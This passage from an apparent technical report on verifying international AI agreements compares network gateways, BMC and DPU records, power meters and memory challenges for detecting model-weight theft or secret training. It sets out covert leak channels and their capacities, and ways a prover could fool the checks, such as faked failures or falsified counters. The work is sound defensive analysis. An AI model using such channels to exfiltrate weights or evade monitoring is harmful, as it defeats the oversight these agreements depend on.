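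This assumption is hard to meet in a building on a rival's territory. A prover could hide a radio transmitter in a server or send signals through the power cables. Cankaya thinks power filters, enclosures and jamming could realistically reduce such leaks to less than a kilobit per second, but not to zero. At one kilobit per second, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years.

Some information could also leak through the gateway. The estimates below are from Cankaya and colleagues. The estimates for model answers and hardware failures assume a cluster of 200,000 GPUs running at full capacity.

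| Leak | Estimated capacity | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Varying the number of packets in each 10-millisecond period | 19 bits per period, or 1,900 bits per second on a 100-gigabit link | Fix the number for each connection |
| Changing the order of packets from different connections | Potentially very high | Set a fixed order |
| Encoding data in small variations in the model's answers | 40 megabits per second | Make the calculations exactly repeatable |
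| Faking hardware failures partway through answers | About 1 kilobit per day | Investigate unusual failure rates |
| Sending hidden instructions into the cluster | Not limited | Reword incoming requests without changing their meaning |

Among the leaks with estimates, the model's answers are the most serious. A prover that controlled every answer could send out a one-terabyte model through them in less than three days at 40 megabits per second. The gateway therefore needs good methods for rerunning the declared work before it can provide strong evidence that no theft or secret training occurred.

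Nobody has built the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, roughly 2,600 times slower than a single 100-gigabit link. There is better evidence for the separate parts. Other researchers have built an active warden from a programmable network switch, and Germany's stock exchange uses 60 FPGA-based devices to record trading traffic, but neither system had to satisfy two rival states.

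A demonstration could consist of one AI server, one gateway and one server for checking the evidence. Cankaya and colleagues expect it to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends exercises in which teams look for ways to evade a verification system, and such a team could try to attack the working gateway.

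### The case for existing components

The main advantage of BMCs and DPUs is that many data centers already have them. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs in DGX B200 servers contains 12,500 BMCs and 25,000 DPUs. The prover would have to change settings, install recording software and restart the servers, but would not have to wait for a new kind of device.

DPUs and BMCs are closer to the workload than a gateway at the cluster's edge. If the gateway records an unexplained terabyte leaving the cluster, DPU records could show which server sent it, and Argus might identify the program. BMC records could show whether the server's GPUs were busy at the time. The gateway also does not record work whose results never leave the cluster, but a BMC could still record the power that work used.

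However, a DPU runs millions of lines of code, far more than a recorder needs. Cankaya describes TrustGuard, a research device that checks another processor's output before releasing it. Its FPGA prototype needed only 3,543 lines of hardware design code. A gateway would need different functions, but TrustGuard suggests that a device with a narrow purpose can be small enough to review thoroughly.

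Relying on one maker is another weakness. A harmful update signed by NVIDIA, or an accidental flaw, could affect all 25,000 DPUs in the example. The gateway reduces this risk because each side can choose its own suppliers, although their processors could also have flaws.

The owner's physical access to DPUs is harder to manage than its access to gateways. Technicians routinely open servers and replace parts, so inspectors would have to protect thousands of cards without preventing repairs. A site with 100,000 GPUs would need only about 75 FPGAs for its external taps under nacicankaya's assumptions, and guards could keep those in a few locked rooms.

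BMC readings also depend on sensors inside the GPUs. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) warns that current GPUs provide little trustworthy data about their own activity, and that a capable adversary could modify the GPUs. It explores using timing and memory measurements instead to detect real work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that NVIDIA specifies 5 percent accuracy for power readings on two old GPU generations, but gives no accuracy figure for the energy counter on the GA100, the chip in its A100 GPU.

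The convenience of existing components probably outweighs these weaknesses for cloud providers and many assessors. It does not outweigh them between rival states, because both the owner and the maker may be adversaries.

### The prover's objection

A prover could reasonably object that the verifier could spy through a device that can read a server's memory. Even if Argus searches only for operating-system records, altered software on the DPU could search for any data in the memory it can access, including passwords.

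Sending the verifier only hashes would protect the original data if the device works correctly. But a compromised device could send 32 bytes of stolen data in place of a 32-byte hash, and the two would look equally random. If its output were limited to one 112-byte commitment every second, it could leak up to 9.7 megabytes a day. A one-terabyte model would take about 280 years to leak at that rate, but a 32-byte encryption key could leak in a single message.

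The prover could instead watch the output and recompute every hash, as in the gateway design. This works well for network traffic, because an optical splitter can give the prover an identical copy. Memory readings are harder to check because the host's memory keeps changing, so the prover cannot repeat a reading later. The DPU would have to give the prover the raw data behind each record, so that the prover could check the hash before releasing the record. The verifier would then need to be sure that the prover had not held back or changed any records.

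The management ports on BlueField cards and BMCs also normally use copper cable. The parties would have to convert the signal to fiber before splitting it passively, and the converter would be another device to inspect.

Joint review of the code is a third possible safeguard. Baker and colleagues recommend simple, open designs that both sides have examined. The prover could also scan the devices, take apart a random sample and physically limit their communications. These steps could work for a small recorder on an FPGA. On a DPU, the parties could review the recording program, but they would still have to rely on NVIDIA's firmware and the chip it runs on.

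Even a correct system may leak a little information through failed checks. According to Cankaya, a device can send one bit by deliberately failing a check. The parties would therefore have to agree on how many failures to allow before they investigate.

#### Checking secrets without revealing them

Hashes alone do not show whether the prover's work was allowed, so someone eventually has to examine some of the original data. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center that the parties build and secure together. Cankaya prefers to put the checking computers inside the prover's facility, so that confidential data never leaves, even in encrypted form.

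Cankaya's version has at least three separate sets of computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each set receives the same data and runs the same checks. A result leaves the room only if every set produces it, and it can be as short as a list of hashes that need investigation.

Rerunning AI work takes powerful chips that the verifier may not trust. Cankaya would pair them with a small, simple computer that the verifier does trust. The small computer sends the powerful chips the inputs but withholds the answer that the prover declared, so they cannot copy it. The small computer then compares their result with the declared answer.

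### Combining several sources

A verifier could use BMC and DPU records as supporting evidence and compare them with readings from separate taps and meters. Suppose a gateway records 10.4 terabytes leaving a cluster in a day, while the DPUs' counts of outgoing traffic total only 8.3. Inspectors would then know to look for the cause of the 2.1-terabyte gap, which may be traffic that passed through another network card or changes someone made to the DPUs' records.

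Matching totals would be weaker evidence, because a prover that controls the DPUs could adjust their counts to match the gateway's or attribute traffic to the wrong servers. But it would also have to make the power readings and storage records consistent with the falsified traffic data, which would give it more chances to make a mistake.

Baker and colleagues describe a similar comparison for computing time. The verifier calculates how many GPU-hours the declared work should have taken:

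GPU-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (a GPU's top speed per hour × share of that speed achieved)

For example, suppose a GPU can do 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ per hour. If the prover declares a training run of 10²⁴ operations and the verifier assumes that the GPUs ran at half their top speed, the run accounts for about 556,000 GPU-hours. If BMC records show 700,000 GPU-hours of activity, about 144,000 are unaccounted for.

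The prover might have used the GPUs less efficiently. If they ran at 40 percent of their top speed, the declared run would account for about 694,000 GPU-hours, or nearly all the activity. The verifier could rerun part of the job to find out which figure is realistic, and could use separate electricity meters to check whether the BMCs had reported all the active hours.

Supporting records could also help explain false alarms. Cankaya notes that a software fault or random memory error may cause a hash mismatch, and that an agreement could collapse if the verifier treated every fault as cheating. If a gateway's record stopped just as many BMCs reported a power failure, the parties would have a plausible innocent explanation to investigate. They should agree on the steps of such an investigation before the first dispute.

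#### Testing memory from nearby

Cankaya suggests memory challenges as another possible source of evidence. The verifier fills a server's memory with random data and then asks for unpredictable pieces of it under a short deadline. If the prover has used that memory for something else, the server must fetch the data from elsewhere or fail to answer.

Reading local memory takes roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server adds about 1 to 2 microseconds. The verifier's device must therefore be close to the server and measure time precisely. A DPU is suitably placed, but a verifier who distrusts the prover could not rely on the DPU's clock or software without further protection. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet shown that a network probe can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

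The test would also interrupt normal work. Filling the memory of a whole group of servers could take tens of minutes, and filling their drives could take hours.

#### A suitable combination for each verifier

| Verifier | Role of BMC and DPU records | Checks to add |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Main evidence | Isolation tests and clean BMC firmware for each new tenant |
| Assessor inside a company | Main evidence about individual servers | Outside power meters, unannounced tests and staff interviews |
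| National regulator | Routine monitoring | Taps on external links, seals and inspections |
| Rival state | Leads for inspectors | Secure gateways, separate power meters, a guarded building and reruns of sampled work |

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* lists claims that tapped traffic could help prove, including that the data center runs only approved models, that nobody is secretly training a model, and that evaluators tested the declared model rather than a decoy. A regulator or rival state would need such evidence for most serious agreements, and should get it from taps the prover does not control.

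Rival states could decide to leave out memory introspection. It would give the verifier useful leads, but the prover would have to accept a device with access to its most sensitive data. Traffic counters and power readings would reveal less and would be easier to check against separate instruments.
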